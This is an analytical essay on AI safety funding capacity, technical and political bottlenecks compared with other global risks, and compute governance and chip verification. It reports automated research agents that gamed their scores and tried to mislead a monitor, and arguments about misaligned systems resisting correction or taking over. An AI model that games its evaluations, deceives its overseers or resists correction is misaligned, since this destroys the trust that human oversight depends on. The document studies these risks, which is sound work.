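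Even if the number of AI safety staff grew by half in 2026, which would be very fast, the money per person would still nearly double. Some of the extra money pays for computing, which researchers need, and some pays higher salaries to people who would have done the work anyway. When funders bid up pay for the same few hundred senior researchers, doubling the budget produces much less than twice the work.

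### Why AI safety has trouble spending more

A field's absorptive capacity is how much more money or staff it can use in a year without a sharp fall in what each dollar or person achieves. People who fund AI safety say the first limit is a shortage of their own staff. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient staff member wrote in May 2026 that dozens of philanthropists hoped to give or invest tens of billions of dollars within several years, but that very few people could vet projects for them. A new grant-maker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Hiring rounds often end with fewer recruits than planned, which leaves the money unspent for another year.

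At those rates, spending $5 billion a year would take 50 to 170 grant-makers. The funders on Manifund's list have about 140 full-time AI safety staff, some of whom work on operations and communications. The field could plausibly find another hundred people, though many of them would have to leave research or policy.

A commenter on the post didn't believe grant-makers were the obstacle, and named five established groups that could each absorb an extra $10 million. SFF's evaluators, who are mostly part-time, already give money to groups like these after a month or two of work. The Coefficient grant-maker replied that groups can have funding gaps because they want other funders, because their extra projects would be less useful than the alternatives, or because Coefficient hasn't had time to look at them again. He also said the slow part was finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders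 to fill them. Another commenter pointed out that the recent graduates Coefficient had hired all came from Harvard or Oxford, which might mean it is overlooking suitable people.

The commenter has a point about established groups, since giving an extra $50 million to five organisations with good records would take few grant-makers. But that is only about 3% of what philanthropists are likely to commit in 2026. To spend billions a year well, the field would need many organisations that don't exist yet. Coefficient approved $160 million for one new organisation, Resolution, which will work on alignment. Coefficient has also begun a general search for other founders.

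Other funding rounds suggest that money is still short for small projects. According to Manifund, one round with $1 million to give out received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the organisers funded 33 of those at an average of about $30,000 each. The other 58 endorsed projects would have cost roughly $1.8 million at that average, which is about what Coefficient committed to AI safety every four hours in August 2026. SFF expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main round but recommended $63 million.

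Small applicants can go without money while large funders struggle to spend theirs, because assessing a grant of $30,000 may take nearly as long as assessing one of $3 million. Coefficient now leaves some small grants to others. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that took over one of Coefficient's programmes, has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000. Coefficient has also simplified its approvals, so a typical grant needs approval from the investigator and one other person. It agreed to an initial $10 million for a new institute, led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, 12 days after the first conversation. Faster approval gets money out sooner, but it may also let through more weak projects.

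Training new researchers costs very little beside these sums. MATS, a research fellowship, takes about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in each cohort, according to its *Stream–applicant matching*. It now runs three cohorts a year. It offers each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing (MATS 2026). A ten-week programme therefore costs about $30,000 per fellow before housing and travel, or about $11 million a year for 360 fellows. Funders could easily pay for ten times as many fellows, but the programme would find it harder to recruit ten times as many mentors, since it already has almost one for each fellow and recruits many of them from the leading AI companies.

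Several research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet some still leave places empty. Their staff may be setting the bar too high, or the field may need people who can work without much supervision. The *Annual Report 2025* of GovAI, a research centre that studies how to govern AI, records 74 people in its three-month fellowships, the most it has ever had. Fellows then need jobs, and a new organisation can hire only as many as its managers can supervise. The grant-maker at Coefficient said his own team could take on only so many recent graduates before it needed more experienced managers.

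Pay is high for a charitable field. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs SFF's grant rounds, advertises engineering jobs at $250,000–350,000 a year. Coefficient encourages the groups it funds to ask for larger salary budgets to compete for staff. But experience takes years to gain, whatever the salary. Coefficient also argues that money now is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

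Other fields have different limits. A government can stockpile masks as fast as factories can make them. Todd thinks pandemic prevention mainly needs engineers and people who can build organisations, who are easier to find than alignment researchers. Nuclear verification needs physicists and engineers with years of training, and many of the most influential jobs are in government and require a security clearance. Climate investment already exceeds a trillion dollars a year, so the field could easily absorb a few billion more.

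### Whether AI systems can do the work instead

If AI systems could do research, a safety group could buy computing when it couldn't find staff. MATS already gives its fellows more money for computing than for living costs, and the AI chip maker Nvidia has committed computing worth $250 million over five years to research in the UK on the safety and security of AI agents. 80,000 Hours mentions evidence that AI systems can outperform people at AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, and the systems have improved since. Many employees of AI companies expect AI systems to automate AI research completely within a year or two, according to the post on grant-makers, though they have reasons to be optimistic about their products. Anthropic has experimented with automated alignment researchers.

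The other three fields would probably gain less from AI systems. These could help design vaccines, solar cells and verification methods, but people must still run clinical trials, build power lines and persuade presidents. 80,000 Hours lists physical work and political processes among the things most likely to resist automation. Much of AI safety research happens entirely on computers, so fewer of its steps depend on people. But AI policy work, a large part of the field, is closer to nuclear policy in this respect.

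Automated researchers would speed up the development of dangerous systems too. Todd estimates that fewer than 10,000 people do research on the most advanced AI, and about 1,000 work on alignment and control. If AI made both groups a hundred times as productive, the safety group would still be about a tenth the size of the other, and would have less time to finish its work. Safety's share of the research would grow only if it received a larger share of the chips, which companies in a race have a reason to use for more powerful models. Companies also control access to the best models, so outside researchers may have to wait for a public release to use them.

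People would have to check the results of automated research, at least at first. Checking is easy when a program either runs or crashes, but judging whether an alignment method will work on a more capable system takes experience. The senior researchers who already have too little time to supervise junior ones would have to supervise automated researchers as well, and a misaligned automated researcher could give them wrong answers that look right. Automation would probably help the field most with engineering, running experiments and other work that a junior researcher could verify.

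## Technical and political bottlenecks

Extra money, staff or automated researchers reduce a risk only if they go toward whatever is holding progress back. The bottleneck is technical if governments and companies would not know what to do even if they were all willing to act. It is political if they know what to do but would not do it.

Money usually overcomes technical bottlenecks more reliably than political ones. Chemists looking for a new material can test hundreds of candidates, but a treaty may depend on a single head of state. Technical progress can also ease political bottlenecks, because people agree to something more readily when it costs them less. The clearest example is the thinning of the ozone layer, a global danger that governments have largely dealt with.

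### Ozone: few producers and a substitute

Manufacturers once put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Without the ozone layer, far more ultraviolet light would reach the ground, causing skin cancer and damaging crops. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, when other propellants were already cheap. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely stopped because they would have cost more and no law required anyone to buy them.

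In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. By then DuPont had restarted its research into replacements, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Once replacements looked feasible, governments tightened the treaty quickly. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 the rich countries brought their own deadline forward to 1996.

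The negotiators also gave countries economic reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, and a fund paid the extra costs of poorer countries that joined. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the treaty, and they have phased out about 99% of the substances it covers. The treaty's scientific panel estimated in 2022 that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and by around 2066 over Antarctica.

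In 1980 the world largely lacked both good substitutes for CFCs and the political support to phase them out, and by 1990 it had both. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before the best substitutes were on sale, which gave chemical companies a reason to finish developing them. The finished substitutes then made the next round of cuts easy to accept. It helped that a few companies made most of the CFCs and that the largest could profit from selling the replacements.

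Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists who sample the air at remote stations reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Scientists could detect the cheating without entering a factory because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere.

### Climate: how cheaper technology eased the politics

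Fossil fuels supply around four-fifths of the world's energy, so replacing them is a much larger job than replacing CFCs. Governments in the 1990s knew roughly how to cut emissions, but almost every option cost more than burning coal. A government that cut emissions first would raise its own citizens' energy bills and share the benefit with everyone else.

Much of that cost has gone. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new large solar plants became about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2023. The price of lithium-ion battery packs fell by a similar proportion, to a little over $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2025. Over several decades, the price of solar panels has dropped by roughly a fifth each time cumulative production doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price to about 11% of its starting level (0.8¹⁰).

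Solar power needed buyers while panels were still expensive. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, which German households paid for through their bills, and Chinese manufacturers later expanded to meet the demand. Buyers who care little about the climate now benefit, and they did not need to agree to a treaty. Texas, where state politicians have mostly opposed climate policy, is among the largest producers of solar and wind power in America. Pakistani households and businesses imported very large numbers of panels in 2024, mainly to escape high electricity prices.

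Expected warming has fallen substantially since governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, when projections for 2100 were 3–3.5°C. The UN Environment Programme's 2025 estimate was 2.8°C under existing policies and 2.3–2.5°C if governments kept all their pledges. The agreement doesn't explain all of the drop. Solar power would probably have become cheaper anyway, and about 0.1°C of the most recent improvement came from changes in how the estimate is calculated. But emissions still haven't peaked. The Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists who track emissions, estimated that fossil fuels and cement released a record 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about 1% more than in 2024.

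Even willing governments would lack cheap ways to make steel and cement, fly long distances or farm without emissions. For electricity and cars the obstacle is now mostly political, and policies there have had mixed results. In *Science* in 2024, Annika Stechemesser and colleagues examined about 1,500 climate policies that 41 countries had adopted between 1998 and 2022. They first searched each country's emissions from electricity, transport, buildings and industry for sudden large drops that comparable countries didn't share, and only then checked which policies had started at about that time. This kept them from choosing policies they already believed in.

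They found 63 clear successes, which together cut emissions by 0.6–1.8 billion tonnes. Most combined several policies. Bans and subsidies rarely produced a large drop alone but often did so alongside a tax or another price incentive, as with coal power in Britain and cars in Norway. The low success rate probably understates what policy achieved, because the method misses gradual effects. It would barely detect the effect of subsidies that made solar panels cheaper worldwide, since every country benefited at once.

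### Nuclear and pandemic risk

The nuclear bottleneck is almost entirely political. Governments know how to take missiles off alert and dismantle warheads, and Russia and the United States have already dismantled tens of thousands. The remaining technical problem is proving that no government has hidden a few warheads. The nine nuclear-armed governments are reluctant to disarm because each believes that its weapons protect it, and no invention has made that protection easier to replace, as solar panels have done for coal.

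Pandemic risk lies between nuclear and climate risk. Using methods that largely exist, willing governments could stock protective equipment, screen DNA orders and improve the air in buildings, though they would struggle to make and distribute a vaccine against an unfamiliar pathogen within weeks. But few voters reward politicians for preventing an outbreak. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed the most contentious part, on how countries share samples of new pathogens and the resulting vaccines. Pandemic defences have one political advantage over disarmament, because a country that prepares well protects its own people whatever its rivals do.

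### Whether anyone knows how to align AI

People who work on AI disagree about both questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the most pessimistic answer to the technical one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training rewards only visible behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour, so a system's goals will probably not be the intended ones. This may do little harm while the system is weak, but a system far more capable than people would have reasons to stop them from correcting it, and the ability to succeed.

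Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first serious failure with superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) would also be the last. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch. They conclude that researchers will not solve alignment in time, and that governments should therefore agree to a worldwide halt and enforce it by monitoring advanced chips. Some people who are less sure of disaster also support a ban. In late 2025, tens of thousands signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it.

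Others think alignment will be solved through repeated testing and correction, as Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models at the time couldn't act or deceive coherently enough for anyone to study the problem. Current models can, and he expects that an extra year or two before they reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic earns its money from these models, which is a reason for caution about his optimism but doesn't refute his argument.

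The two sides disagree mainly about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, and evidence from 2026 gives some support to each. AI agents misbehaved in public while they were still too weak to cause a catastrophe, which is the kind of early warning optimists expect. But Anthropic admitted that its pre-release testing had failed to reveal the severity of the misalignment behind its own security incidents. The company then added tests for that behaviour, but this approach works only if people also detect the next problem in time.

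According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. His remark leaves open whether more time would be enough to solve these problems.

Those who see competition as the main obstacle often agree with Amodei that safety work would succeed if companies slowed down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does (4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, 1 rather than 0 if the other races), so both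 race and score 1, although both would have preferred 3.

An expected penalty of more than 1 for racing would reverse the choice. If inspectors caught a racing company half the time, the fine would have to exceed 2. The trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol similarly lowered the reward for staying out. A cheap way to make AI systems safe without slowing them down would also change the scores, much as new refrigerants and solar panels did. Companies would presumably adopt such methods but resist ones that put them months behind. Alignment research could therefore make political agreement easier even if it never solved the whole problem.

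On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, doubling alignment research again would remove very little risk, and nearly all of the useful work would be campaigning for a treaty. On Amodei's view, research is productive, and slowing development makes each researcher's work more valuable because there is more time to use it. Someone unsure which view is right can reasonably support both research and a slowdown, but would still have to decide how long the slowdown should last.

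### What automated researchers can fix

Part of the technical bottleneck is a shortage of researchers' time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, say they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. How much further work could achieve therefore depends partly on whether AI systems can do the research themselves. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the job to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three have ties to Anthropic, so the company was partly assessing its own product.

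The researchers chose ten known failures, including deception, flattering the user's opinions, complying with disguised harmful requests, and exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method and write it up. A separate monitor read the code and rejected anything that used test data or copied behaviour from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and an evaluator returned a score. The five agents could see each other's results.

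The score measures how much of the distance to perfection a method covers on each test:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. Three to five tests covered each failure, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their results, which drops sharply if any one result is low. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. A method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

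The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For every failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations with an automated auditor called Petri, the improved models behaved better than the originals in almost every comparison. These checks make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to pass particular tests.

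For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction.

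The test favored the agents, which could revise their designs repeatedly, while the researchers submitted one design and never saw a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts per failure, so luck inflates it somewhat. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across runs and the human proposals closed only 20%, but Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did just 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

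An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Excluding the training chips, five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day.

In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% may overstate the method's success, because the agent was optimising its score from Petri, the independent check in the main experiment, and there was no comparable check afterwards.

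Monitoring also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. In eight, they tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying hard to hide their cheating, and the monitor was the same model as the agents, so a more deceptive system might escape notice.

The study's largest limitation is that Chen and colleagues picked failures that researchers could already measure. They point out that some dangerous failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The results are compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which concerns behaviour that appears only in much more capable systems.

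Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain what could go wrong if each generation of AI helps to align the next and people must judge the work without a good test. Even if no system sabotages the research, both the people and the AI agents may overlook the same systematic error. Developers would then believe they had succeeded, which is worse than knowing they had failed. If each handover carried an independent 5% chance of a serious undetected error, the chance of getting through ten handovers without one would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The real chance could be lower if errors build on earlier ones, or higher if later systems catch them.

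Automation has probably eased the technical bottleneck for measurable failures, but has helped much less with failures that nobody can yet measure. The next dollar may therefore achieve more by funding the design of a test for one of those failures than by funding another attempt to improve a score on an existing test.

### What companies and governments accepted in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Amodei signed, as did other senior figures at his company and at OpenAI. The signatories reasoned that society may need the option to buy time, but that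 competition discourages any company or country from acting alone, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. IFP, a think tank, later counted more than 1,300 signatories.

Amodei's September essay went further and set out three steps. First, companies would give permanent access similar to an employee's to outside evaluators, who could check how models are trained and whether the company keeps its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits to the speed of progress. They might need government help to do this, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, including China's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to the first step.

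The outside evaluators are the part of the plan that might change the companies' incentives, since a promise to hold back means little if nobody can check whether a rival is keeping it. The later steps depend on governments, and the two most important, the United States and China, both reacted badly. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that whoever wins at AI wins. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Chinese officials had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China and preserve America's lead.

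Trump did agree to voluntary oversight on 29 September, when he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four layers are controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor and oversight by the company's board. The accord creates no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The administration has since put some pressure on developers to comply. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, gave developers until 31 December to hire their outside auditors.

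American officials have also shown that they can stop a release without a new law. Fortune (2026) reported that earlier in the year Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of a model. The government acted case by case and published few rules, so companies can't easily plan for such decisions, and a later president could stop making them.

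American states have passed binding laws, but these deal mainly with disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and The Decoder mentions another transparency measure in Illinois, SB 315. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes adding regular risk reports and independent evaluation to what California and New York require. Public disclosure can embarrass a careless company and give regulators new information, but it doesn't let them keep a dangerous model off the market.

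The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models and puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful ones, such as assessing and reducing severe risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test these models itself, order changes and withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are the closest existing rules to the penalty in the two-company example, but the Commission can't stop a company from training a model in America and using it there.

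The Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November. By early December, members had drafted three bills that would each create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the strongest is the SAFE AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside companies and allow a federal body to limit how fast a developer's models improve. It could also require companies to keep meaningful human oversight, which would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

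Most of the act's provisions would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. On his timetable, most of the rules would start at least ten months too late. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt models would start much sooner. But the bill may not pass. The Associated Press found no consensus on what a final law should contain (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, carried by WPXI), and Trump still opposes anything that might slow the industry. The story also cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

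Public opinion may eventually move a president, as it has on other subjects, but it won't solve the problem of verifying that China keeps its promises. IFP recommends that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures before either side agrees to slow down. If this technical work succeeded, it would ease a political obstacle, because a government that wanted an agreement could check its rival's promises instead of having to trust them.

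## Control over essential inputs

A government can check a rival's promises much more easily when breaking them requires something rare. If thousands of people could do something dangerous but all needed an input that only a handful of firms make, the authorities could watch those firms instead of everyone. Researchers call such an input a chokepoint. The Montreal Protocol benefited from one, because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs.

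Control also works better when the dangerous activity needs a lot of the input and outsiders can see where the input goes. Suppose each illegal purchase independently has a 3% chance of being detected. Someone who needs 100 purchases then has about a 95% chance of being detected at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), compared with 3% for someone who needs only one.

The table compares four inputs. Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, and a chip twice as powerful counts as two H100-equivalents.

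| Input | How scarce it is | How outsiders detect it | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | About 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 | Satellites spot sites with about 10,000 or more | One firm fabricates about 90% of advanced chips |
| Fissile material | Roughly 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 560 of separated plutonium; 25 kg or 8 kg may be enough for a bomb | Radiation, and traces around plants | Just over a dozen countries enrich uranium |
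| Synthetic DNA | Cheap and plentiful; tiny amounts are enough | Only the seller sees the sequence | Dozens of companies, plus laboratories with their own machines |
| Fossil fuels | Nearly 9 billion tonnes of coal and over 100 million barrels of oil a day | Trade and tax records | 57 producers account for 80% of recent carbon dioxide emissions |

On these figures, AI has the best chokepoint of the four risks. Its weaknesses concern who would control the inputs and what they could observe.

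### From lithography machines to AI developers

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that these machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make about 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to Epoch AI, and Samsung makes most of the rest.

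An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly. Three companies make it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, a step called advanced packaging. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds no alternative to TSMC's packaging that is comparable in scale or quality.

Four American companies (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) design most AI chips. In 2025 they used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output, because phones and personal computers also need advanced processors. A government that wanted to limit AI without disrupting the phone industry would do better to control memory and packaging than processors. Memory is already the tighter constraint. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip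 Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three memory suppliers as effectively sold out and forecasts a shortage through 2027.

Most finished chips go to a few buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. The five leading developers that Epoch tracks are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so their cloud providers could cut them off. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek also train advanced models, with far fewer chips.

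Most AI chips are used for something other than building the most advanced models. Of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, by Epoch AI's best guess. To control AI development, inspectors would therefore have to know how chips were being used as well as how many there were.

### The case for governing AI through compute

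Sastry and colleagues identify four inputs to AI: data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data and algorithms are easy to copy once they are public. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict RSA, an encryption method, but failed because RSA was only information. Restricting skilled people would conflict with their rights to privacy and free association, and nobody has a good way to measure talent. Compute is easier to control because chips are physical objects. Inspectors can count them, owners can deny people access to them, and a large group of chips draws so much power that it is hard to hide.

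The paper describes three ways governments could use control over chips. They could see who can train a powerful model, for instance through a registry of chips or reports from cloud companies. They could steer chips towards useful work such as defensive research. And they could enforce rules, by making access to large clusters depend on safety checks or by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run.

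Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on how people use AI models need to be accompanied by rules on how companies develop them. Training a model takes thousands of chips, but running one copy takes few, so regulators could hardly find every harmful user. Someone could also steal a model, and a dangerous system might cause harm inside the company that built it before its release.

Control over chips can fail because specialised models can be dangerous with little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4, and a model for designing pathogens might need as little. Because Meta had published Llama 2 Chat, researchers were also able to remove its safety training with $200 and a single chip. Better algorithms steadily lower the amount of compute needed for any given ability. Control over chips is thus most useful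 against the risks of the largest new models, including loss of control, and much less useful against misuse of small or older ones.

### What inspectors could check, and when

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: stopping known data centres from breaking the rules, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding chips that nobody has declared. The table lists the main methods for these jobs.

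| Method | What it shows | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | In commercial use |
| Visits by inspectors | Which chips are at a site | Established, but intrusive |
| Remote video inspection | The same, from a distance | Fairly established |
| Power and heat measurement | Where large sites are | Usable for rough detection |
| Whistle-blower schemes and staff interviews | Secret work that employees know about | Nearly ready, with uncertain effect |
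| Devices that intercept traffic between chips | Whether the chips did the declared work | Needs research |
| Meters inside the chips | How much computation took place | Needs years of research |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the visits and video checks as ready, and proposes using export controls as a trial run for a later AI agreement. That seems sensible, since a government already has a reason to find out where its exported chips went.

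*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. For example, software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy, but only where the cloud company cooperated and nobody tried to fool it. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but its owner can access the counters through the chip's low-level software. A secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and chips containing it would take another four years to become widespread. Even if companies started now, a treaty that relied on such meters could not work fully for five and a half to eight years.

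Other methods could fill part of the gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checking, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Three are technical (chip features, network taps and sensors) and three rely on people (whistle-blower schemes, interviews and ordinary espionage). The human layers need little preparation, but the technical ones will probably remain possible to circumvent until researchers solve a long list of problems. Ansari adds that the hardware needn't be tamper-proof. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals that show when someone has broken them, and a similar standard would make chip meters easier to build.

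Undeclared chips are harder to control. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building, so one classifier detected every such site in its sample from satellite images. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

Satellites could help to enforce a loose limit on the computation used to train AI, but a violator could break a strict one from a building that looks like any other. The strictest training limit in the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare is 10²⁴ operations, and the loosest is 10²⁷. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would reach the strictest limit in 29 days, while 100,000 would take about ten months to reach the loosest.

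Records make it easier to search for hidden AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unexplained. They doubt that anyone could easily hide 100,000 in one place, but can't rule it out. Even a small hidden site could help someone cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on declared chips can't stop people from developing better algorithms in a secret data centre.

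### Export controls on China

US controls on chip exports to China are the main real-world test of this chokepoint. The government introduced them in October 2022, extended them to more chips in 2023, and has since both tightened and loosened them. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules, but allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200.

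The formal rule followed in January 2026. Officials would consider each application separately, sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's American sales of the product, an outside laboratory would test the chips, and the government would take a 25% tariff (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Checks on buyers were weak in at least some cases. The *New York Times* visited the listed address of one approved company, New Matrix, and found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*.

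Few chips arrived anyway, because Beijing delayed them. In July an American official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). China then introduced its own import licences, and by August had let some H200s in (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong by November. Chinese companies owned about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the chips in Hong Kong alone would have raised the country's stock by roughly half.

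On 16 November the US government also issued an interim rule barring Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely in foreign data centres. A day later Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

The controls have greatly limited how much AI computing power China has, although Chinese companies might have bought fewer American chips than others even without the rules, as Beijing's behaviour this year suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5%, and falling. The estimate omits smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

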